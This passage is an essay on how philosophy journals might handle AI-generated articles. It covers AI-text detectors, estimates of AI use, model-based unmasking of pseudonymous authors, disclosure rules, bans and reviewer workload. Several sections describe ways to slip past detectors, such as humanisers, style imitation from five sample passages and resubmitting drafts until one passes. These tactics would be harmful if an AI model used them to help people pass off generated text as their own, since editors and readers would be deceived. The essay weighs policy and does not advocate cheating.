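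Editors should therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate unless they have good evidence that the false positive rate is tiny. They could request early drafts or ask the author a few questions about the argument. Questions would suit the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* better, since early drafts may contain the identifying metadata that it tells pseudonymous authors to remove.

The editors would also need permission to run the check. Daily Nous advises referees not to put manuscripts into detectors, partly because this may breach confidentiality, and the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* forbids uploading them to Pangram. A journal with a suitable computer could avoid the problem by using it to run an open-source detector such as MELD, though Noichl suspects that MELD is less accurate than Pangram on text from the newest models.

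### Noichl's estimate for philosophy

Estimates like Noichl's 12% for 2026 depend heavily on the method. He collected papers from two free journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, and two large archives, PhilSci-Archive and PhilPapers. The two journals supplied only 568 papers from 2021 onwards, so most of the published papers in his sample must come from the archives. Philosophers who deposit their work there may use AI more or less than others. The 2026 sample is also incomplete, because only about a third of that year's PhilPapers records were available.

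He calibrated MELD separately for each source to a 1% false positive rate. In its developers' tests, MELD caught 99.7% of AI texts at that rate. If 12% of the 2026 papers scored above the threshold and those error rates held, about 11% involved AI. If MELD caught only 80% of the AI text that philosophers produce, the true share would be nearly 14%. If the false positive rate had risen to 5%, perhaps because people had picked up phrases from the models they read, the true share would be about 7%.

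The estimate could easily be wrong by a third, which supports the warning about detectors and thresholds that Daily Nous printed with it. Even 7% would mean that AI text regularly gets into published philosophy. The philosophy figure isn't directly comparable with She's 12.4% for biomedicine, which counts every article with at least one flagged passage.

### Unmasking pseudonymous authors

The technology that would let editors check a declaration can also reveal who wrote an article. Desai and colleagues gave language models a single text, with no web access or list of candidate authors, and asked who wrote it. Their largest test used 15,136 reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, whose authors had never been publicly identified. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. On a sample of these reviews, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when it was given the conference's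 public list of reviewers.

Fable 5.2 also named at least one author of 46% of new papers on language technology, and of 42% of those that didn't cite the authors' own work. The topic alone seldom reveals who wrote a paper. When another model, Claude Opus 5.5, was given only five keywords for each paper and asked to name two researchers who worked on the problem, it named an author of 12% of the papers. With the full text, it named an author of 76% of the same papers.

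The models identify people whose writing was probably in their training data. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the conference reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and none of those by people it rated as unfamiliar. A graduate student with no publications is therefore fairly safe from identification for now, but a professor with thirty articles is not. The new email account and clean files that the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* recommends don't disguise a pseudonymous author's prose. Authors who published under pseudonyms in 2021 can't change this, because their articles are already online.

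Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, asks what this means for peer review. A commenter replied that anonymous review in philosophy already depends partly on honour, since reviewers could often identify the author but choose not to. That is reasonable for reviewers, but readers furious about an article on race or sex have made no promise not to look. They may also get the wrong name. Fable 5.2 was rarely both very confident and wrong, but someone who wants a culprit may not care how confident it was, and a philosopher who didn't write the article could get the abuse that the pseudonym was meant to prevent.

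Authors can make themselves somewhat harder to identify by having a model rewrite their prose. In Desai and colleagues' tests, rewriting reduced the identification rate for private reviews from about 41% to 15%. It made less difference for papers, probably because their content also helps identify the author.

This conflicts with the use of detectors. A philosopher who writes every word of an article and then has a model disguise her style may get a high score from Pangram, and a ban on AI-generated text would make her choose between safety and publication. Under Singer's scheme, she could declare what she did and still publish. This is a better argument for disclosure at his journal than any he gives, because it rests on the journal's purpose. His labels would need another option, though, since she is neither a prompter nor, in any ordinary sense, a co-author with AI.

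### Humanisers and the arms race

In 2025 Pangram was ahead in the arms race that Singer fears, and StealthGPT had little success in helping long texts evade it. StealthGPT also damaged what it rewrote. Jabarian and Imas print a news item by Claude Sonnet 4 about a bill on cultural training for North Dakota legislators. StealthGPT's version adds a state employee called Whitney Mangus and attributes the bill's failure partly to "a recent court loss", although the legislature had simply voted it down. If a humaniser made similar changes to an article on Kant, a competent referee would probably reject it. Contributors could correct the damage by hand, but they would have to understand the article and do some work on it.

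Imitating a particular writer's style is a more serious threat. In the test The Decoder describes, researchers gave three 2026 models five passages by an author and asked them to write in the same style. Detection rates fell sharply. Most philosophers could easily supply five passages of their own. Established scholars are therefore among the people best able to evade detection, and their claims to have written an article would also seem the most plausible.

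Money probably matters less than Singer fears. A contributor can check a draft on Pangram for about $5 before submitting it. If each rewritten version had an independent 5% chance of escaping detection, checking fourteen versions, for about $70, would give a better than even chance of finding at least one that passed. Versions from the same humaniser would tend to fail for the same reasons, so the real cost could be much higher, though skill and patience would probably still matter more than wealth.

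Detection is improving too. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right for 27% of texts, whereas the best current models get both right for 91%. Accuracy closely tracked general ability, so the same progress that improves AI-generated articles also improves detectors. But nobody had tried to disguise most of these texts.

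Contributors who lie also have to fool future detectors. Sports authorities keep athletes' samples and retest them years later with better methods, and anyone can likewise retest a published article. Munger expects public dashboards to rank journals by their share of AI-generated text, and tenure committees to check candidates' papers. Someone who fools Pangram in 2026 could therefore still be exposed in 2030, when they may have a career to lose. This risk deters philosophers with a reputation more than it deters someone who submits anonymously from a disposable email address.

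### Suspicion, bans and labels

Jean d'Aspremont, an international lawyer, thinks academics should stop trying to detect AI in each other's writing. In *Against the Suspicion of Machines*, d'Aspremont (2026) describes a "permanent sniff test" in which scholars read manuscripts anxiously for signs of AI. He argues that this suspicion protects a myth of the author as a single sovereign mind, though writers have always had outside help. He compares it to the old view that serious scholars should not blog. He finds it more reasonable to object to AI because of its environmental harm or the concentration of capital it makes possible.

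Singer is right that authors have always had help, which makes any sharp line between human and AI writing somewhat arbitrary. But that doesn't make the amount of help unimportant. Ruth discussed her article with friends and used a library, and she still did something that Tom did not. The comparison with blogging is also weak, because a blog changes where scholars publish, not who writes the sentences.

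His complaint about suspicion is stronger, and it applies to Singer's scheme as well as to a ban, because both would have editors test honest authors. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) describes a related problem, in which readers use an author's reliance on AI as an excuse to dismiss the work. Schuklenk, who distrusts detectors, would avoid these problems by not asking who wrote the text, but readers would then lose information that some of them reasonably want.

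Unreliable detection undermines a ban more than a disclosure rule. Suppose 100 people have AI-generated articles they would like to publish, and 40 of them are honest. Those 40 would submit nothing under a ban, but would declare their role under a disclosure rule. The other 60 would claim to be authors under either policy. A detector that catches 95% of them lets three through, and one that catches half lets 30 through. Without a working detector, a ban would keep out only the honest people, while a disclosure rule would still produce 40 accurate labels. Readers could trust the label "prompter" even then, because hardly anyone would claim that a model wrote an article they had written themselves.

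Detection failure therefore harms a ban more than a disclosure rule, but how much more depends on how many people declare. I assumed 40 in 100 would. If only one in 40 did, as among the papers suspected of AI writing, the two policies would do about equally badly. Detection failure also creates a problem specific to a disclosure rule. Singer would print the detector's estimate beside each article, so a liar who escaped detection would gain apparent evidence that a human wrote the article.

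Munger's colleague Drew Dimmery worries that once journals build Pangram into their procedures, they will keep using it even as it becomes less and less useful. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular audits, like stress tests for banks. A journal could test its detector every year on old human-written articles and new AI-generated ones, including humanised versions and imitations of particular authors. If the detector performed poorly, the journal could stop printing its estimate but still ask contributors to declare their role.

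## What happens if journals invite AI-generated articles

Singer's argument shows at most that a journal should publish a good AI-generated article once reviewers have approved it. If a journal invites such articles, its editors and reviewers also have to read the ones it rejects.

Until recently, authors did most of the work involved in a submission. Ruth spent a year on her article, and an editor might need twenty minutes to decide whether to send it to referees. Tom spent about a minute on his, but the editor still needs twenty. The chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a large AI conference, gave this as a reason for requiring humans to write the papers. They argued that submitting AI-generated text "externalises the cost of verifying that work", leaving reviewers to do the checking.

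Bad AI-generated papers may also take longer to refute than bad human ones. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a discussion on a computer science mailing list, a reviewer wrote that sensing something "off" in such papers was fairly quick, but finding where the argument failed took much more work. The reviewer had seen only a few such papers.

### How far submissions have grown

Some editors do report a sharp rise in submissions. *The New Atlantis*, an American journal of essays on science and technology, received fewer than 10 unsolicited submissions a month before ChatGPT and 83 in July 2026, according to Entangled Text's *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026). *Human authorship is becoming a premium product* (Neely, 2026) adds that detectors found AI use in a growing share of them. The editors also discovered that a few pieces they had already published began as drafts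 written partly by AI.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. Its program committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. It adopted the rules, but the public list had 1,665 papers in November, before the videos that STOC now requires from authors were due. The organisation researcher Leonhard Dobusch collects more figures, including some for research grants, in *GenAI is not breaking academia. It highlights what was already broken* (governance across borders, 2026).

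| Venue | Earlier | Latest | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Atlantis*, unsolicited submissions per month | Under 10 | 83 | More than eightfold |
| STOC, papers | About 800 | 1,665 | About double |
| ICLR, an AI conference, papers | 20,000 | 60,000 | Triple |
| European Research Council starting grants, applications | 4,807 | 7,710 | 60% |
| *Organization Science*, submissions since ChatGPT | Not given | Not given | 42% |

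Editors in applied linguistics and writing studies also report that submissions have doubled or tripled in a year, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026). The evidence from *Bioethics* is weaker than the word "flooding" suggests. That word comes from the headline of Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals*. In the passage it quotes, Schuklenk mentions only a "double-digit number" of submissions with strong signs of machine generation, many of them with false university affiliations. He suspected someone was testing the journal's detection systems.

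Most of these figures show growth without showing what caused it. The comparison for *The New Atlantis* spans more than three and a half years, during which the journal may also have become better known. The growth at STOC could partly be good news, since AI now helps theorists solve problems that had been open for decades. *Organization Science* comes closest to identifying a cause, because its AI task force attributed nearly all the growth to AI-generated writing and found that the quality of writing had declined. Even so, some of the people who used AI might have submitted papers anyway and used it only because it had become common.

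None of the figures measures the effect of an invitation. The NeurIPS position paper track forbade AI-generated text in 2026, yet the share of its papers in which Pangram flagged every passage as AI-generated rose from 8.2% in 2025 to 28.2% in 2026. The 2026 figure depends heavily on how the software divides up a paper, and fell to about 2% when the chairs used passages of around 100 words, but the comparison between years used the same method. If so many AI-generated papers arrive where they are forbidden, an invitation might add fewer than editors fear. But it would also bring in honest people who now hold back, and nobody knows how many there are.

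FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, may provide some evidence. It prohibited AI-generated text for 2026, but Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may now use it if they disclose it and take full responsibility. If submissions rise much faster there than at similar conferences, the policy change will be a likely reason.

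### What six good articles would cost

Suppose an invitation brought the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* 300 extra submissions, 2% of them good enough to publish. These numbers are invented, though 300 is more than three times what the journal had received by the time its first issue came out. If the editors spent twenty minutes on each submission, they would need 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to find the six publishable articles.

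Refereeing would take much more time. Suppose the editors send out all six good submissions and a tenth of the bad ones, and that two referees spend five hours each on every article. About 35 articles would go to referees, who would spend about 350 hours on them. If the referees recognised all six good articles, the editors and referees would have spent about 76 hours for each one. The table shows how this figure changes with the share of the 300 submissions that are good.

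| Share good | Good articles | Editors' hours per good article | Editors' and referees' hours per good article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 or 2 | 67 | 276 |
| 2% | 6 | 17 | 76 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 22 |
| 20% | 60 | 2 | 16 |

The journal accepted about one in eight of the first papers it decided on. If those were the good ones, the same assumptions imply that finding each good human-written article takes about 20 hours. Finding a good AI-generated article would take almost four times as many hours if 2% of AI-generated submissions were good, but hardly any more if 10% were. The case for an invitation could change within a year or two as models improve, even if nobody changed their mind about what journals are for.

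Singer could also reduce the editors' reading time by having an AI reviewer screen every submission first. If it passed 80% of the good submissions and 10% of the bad ones, the editors would have to read only 34 of the 300. They would spend about 11 hours to find five good articles instead of 100 hours to find six. The time saved would probably shrink, though, because contributors can test their drafts on the same models and revise them until they pass.

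### What a ban would save

A ban would not save the editors all of those 100 hours, since some people would ignore it. The NeurIPS chairs, who included Seth Lazar, rejected 178 of 969 submissions without review and gave the people who submitted another 123 the chance to prove that their use of AI was within the rules. Together, these made up 31% of the submissions.

The chairs had to do a lot of work before they could reject papers. They tested Pangram on twelve kinds of AI use, from proofreading to writing a passage from scratch, and set thresholds that varied with the circumstances. In 22 cases they rejected a paper partly because its authors had denied using AI or left out the declaration. Authors who appealed had to supply a version history and show that the AI's edits had added no new substance, and someone had to read what they submitted.

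Once the chairs had done this work, though, they could reject 178 papers without asking reviewers to follow the arguments. At ten hours of refereeing per paper, that would save up to 1,780 hours, although the chairs might have desk-rejected some of those papers anyway.

How much time a ban saves a journal's editors depends mostly on its detector. Suppose that 200 of the 300 AI-generated submissions would arrive, undisclosed, even under a ban. A detector that caught 95% of them would leave the editors ten to read in full, which would take a little over three hours. One that caught half would leave 100, which would take 33 hours. The editors would also have to investigate flags and hear appeals, but a ban with a good detector would still save most of their time. Good detection saves much more reading under a ban than under a disclosure rule.

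### Making contributors do more of the work

Eva and colleagues would have contributors do some of the reviewing before they submit. Under their Sponsorship Model, a journal considers an AI-generated paper only if at least one human sponsors it. They imagine two logicians, Laura and Bill, who ask an AI to survey a large literature in an original way. Laura and Bill review the result as they would any other paper, including checking the citations. If they think it excellent, they submit it as an AI paper and vouch for it.

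Eva and colleagues also recommend limiting the number of AI submissions, and suggest four ways to do it. A journal could

1. review only a fixed number each year;
2. let each philosopher sponsor only one a year;
3. require at least three sponsors for each paper; or
4. make anyone who sponsors an AI paper wait a year before sending the journal a paper of their own.

The year's wait is ingenious, because philosophers would sponsor an AI paper only if they thought it better than what they could write. But it wouldn't deter people who don't write philosophy, and they may well send in the worst submissions. Requiring three sponsors would probably do more for quality, since three people would have to read the paper and risk their reputations on it. A fixed yearly number would protect the editors' time most reliably, but they would still have to choose which papers to read, and taking them in order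 of arrival would favor the people who generated them fastest.

The limits on sponsors work only if the editors know who the sponsors are. At the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, one person with three email addresses could pose as three sponsors, unless the journal required real names for AI-generated articles. Any limit on papers declared as AI-generated also gives contributors a reason not to declare them. A philosopher who had worked with a model for months might call herself the author to avoid losing a year of submissions.

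STOC avoids that problem by letting each person be an author of at most five submissions, whether a human or an AI wrote them. Submissions doubled anyway, perhaps because the cap doesn't limit the number of authors. Five would be generous in philosophy, where many journals consider only one paper from a person at a time.

Alexandru Volacu, a political philosopher at the University of Bucharest, argues in Justice Everywhere that submission caps don't make work authentic, because people can submit whichever of their AI-generated papers they think best. That is a good objection if journals are supposed to contain only human work, but Singer could welcome the result. A contributor who has generated fifty articles and may submit only one has to read them and choose, so the editors don't have to.

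The *2027 Author Guidelines* of CVPR, a computer vision conference, link the number of papers people may submit to the supply of reviewers. Each author may submit up to 25 papers, but only one of them may have no author with the publication record required to review for CVPR. A philosophy journal could similarly ask everyone who submits an AI-generated article to referee two others. But Tom would be a poor referee, and might well have a model write his reports.

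STOC's most unusual requirement is a video talk of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author must appear. The talk must explain the paper's main ideas and how it relates to earlier work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. If they don't send a video, the committee treats the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

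Singer could hardly accept that last rule, because it would let a reviewer reject an excellent article. STOC has a reason for the rule that doesn't apply to a journal. Researchers also meet at conferences, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions wastes the audience's time. A journal would have other reasons to ask for a video, which would show whether the person vouching for an article understands it and would take time to make. Tom could generate fifty articles in an afternoon, but recording fifty talks would take him at least 17 hours, and he would have to learn what the articles argued. But contributors to Singer's journal who need a pseudonym can't show their faces.

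### Separate journals and prizes

A separate venue would spare existing journals the extra submissions. César Hidalgo explains in *Why I Made a Journal for AI-Generated Papers* that scholars already use AI a lot but do so secretly, mixing its output with their own. He created his journal, JAIGP, so that they could use AI openly. A paper there needs endorsements to reach the next stage, and too many failed attempts lead to a ban. Hidalgo chose the first rules, but members now vote every month on rules such as how many endorsements a paper needs and who may give them.

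The voting is an interesting experiment with an obvious risk, because people who want to publish in the journal decide how hard it should be to get in. They have some reason not to make it too easy, since publication in a journal that accepts everything is worth very little. Hidalgo says he doesn't mind whether JAIGP lasts, as long as it helps establish AI-generated papers as a category with its own rules.

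A separate journal serves Singer's purpose less well. People who want to pass off AI-generated text as their own have no reason to send it there, so other journals would still have to screen for it. And if Tom's article on promises to the dead appeared in JAIGP, few philosophers who work on promises would see it.

The Sanders Foundation's prize for AI-assisted essays may reach more of them. Weinberg reports that this prize and the traditional one are each worth $20,000, and that both winning essays will appear in the journal *Analytic Philosophy*. An essay counts as AI-assisted if a model contributed to any of its arguments, distinctions, objections or evidence, or significantly to the writing. This definition covers a philosopher who takes an objection from a model and writes it up in her own words, but Singer's roles do not. The prize relies on entrants to disclose honestly how they used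 AI, including their prompts.

This prize has one deadline and one winner, so it can't fill a journal with AI-generated articles. It could still attract many entries, since $20,000 is a lot for an essay. The two competitions share an administrator and a deadline, which should make their essays easier to compare, although different kinds of philosopher may enter each. Singer's journal could try something similar by announcing a special issue and agreeing to read, say, 40 AI-generated submissions. At twenty minutes each, the editors would need only about 13 hours to learn how many were any good.

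### Referees, jobs and the motive to do philosophy

Inviting AI-generated articles might also leave journals with fewer willing referees. Philosophers referee without pay largely as a service to one another, and some would not see refereeing Tom's article as such a service. Eva and colleagues reply that a good article helps its readers, whoever wrote it. They add that if referees irrationally refused to read papers by left-handed people, journals would have a practical but not a principled reason to avoid those papers.

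That is true, but a practical problem can be enough to ruin a journal. Hiding an article's origin from referees, as Eva and colleagues suggest, could make this problem worse, because a referee who objected to AI-generated work and found out later would probably never referee for that journal again. It would be safer to ask referees in advance whether they are willing to read such work, and to invite only as much as the willing referees can handle.

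A bigger worry is that if AI-generated articles crowded humans out of the journals, philosophers would find it hard to publish enough to get or keep a job. Eva and colleagues think this is unlikely under their model, but they consider what would follow if it happened. They admit that someone like Maria, who needs six good publications for tenure and has five when AI takes over the journals, might lose her job. But they argue that in the long run, committees would notice that publications no longer helped them judge candidates, and would look at teaching, service or work published before AI took over.

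This reply explains how committees would choose between candidates, but the objection also concerns the number of jobs. If a university pays philosophers partly for research and no longer needs them to do it, it may leave posts empty and ask the remaining staff to teach more. Eva and colleagues hope that students will move to the humanities as AI automates technical work. They may be right, but few people would want to base a career on this forecast. Work published before the takeover also wouldn't help new graduates, because they wouldn't have any.

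Volacu reaches a similar view about careers, but his argument doesn't depend on journals inviting AI-generated articles. He describes a collective action problem, in which each academic gains by submitting AI-generated papers even though everyone is worse off when they all do it. In a 2025 survey he cites, 37% of researchers were willing to have a model write a full draft. He tentatively favours basing careers more on teaching or public impact than on publications, though he admits that he would lose out. If Volacu is right, a ban that journals can't enforce won't protect jobs. Universities will face the problem whatever Singer does, which makes the argument about jobs a weaker objection to his proposal.

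One objection is that people will stop doing philosophy if they can't publish it. Eva and colleagues point to teaching and conversation, and reply that philosophical geniuses already crowd out other philosophers from the best journals, who carry on anyway. They also note that chess became more popular after computers surpassed the best players.

Neither comparison is entirely reassuring. Geniuses write slowly enough to leave room for others, and an ambitious student can hope to become one. Human chess tournaments remain closed to computers, so the comparison supports human-only journals just as well. Ruth might well have thought about promises with no hope of publishing, but it is harder to believe she would have spent a year on it. This objection would be much weaker if journals set aside most of their space for human authors.

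### The literature as a whole

Even if each AI-generated article deserves publication, a literature full of them could be worse than the one philosophers have now. Thomas Metcalf argues in *Philosophy & Technology* that if many or most humanities manuscripts are AI-generated, "safe, technical, and insular" articles will dominate the literature even more than they already do and will crowd out radically innovative work. He blames the incentives in academic publishing combined with what models will soon be able to do.

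No referee could prevent this by judging articles one at a time, because a safe, competent article may meet every standard on Singer's list. Eva and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect models to help philosophers escape groupthink by finding possibilities they have ignored. The best AI results so far partly support each side. A new method for finding minimum spanning trees, for example, is a technical contribution but hardly a safe one. Singer's labels would help researchers settle the matter by letting them check whether the labelled articles were more cautious than the rest. His journal is better placed than most to resist the trend, because it exists to publish arguments that other journals might find too risky.

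Metcalf's prediction partly concerns incentives that predate language models, and Dobusch makes this his main point. He thinks AI does most damage where academia was already broken, because it removes the effort that had kept bad arrangements bearable. A 2016 simulation suggested that as submissions grow, the results of peer review soon resemble a random walk. Dobusch thinks research funding was already a kind of lottery and that AI has made it easier to enter. In experiments, evaluators also marked down highly novel grant proposals, so the preference for safe work didn't begin with AI. He doubts that a machine trained on what the dominant journals have published would correct their biases.

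One reform he favours is awarding some grants by open lottery. A journal could use the same method to fill a yearly quota of AI-generated submissions, which would remove the advantage of prompting fastest. It would need to limit each person to one entry to stop someone like Tom from submitting fifty.

Dobusch is persuasive about where the faults came from, but journals that have coped with them for years may still fail under the extra load of AI-generated articles. Someone should repair the faults, but until then it makes sense to limit that load.
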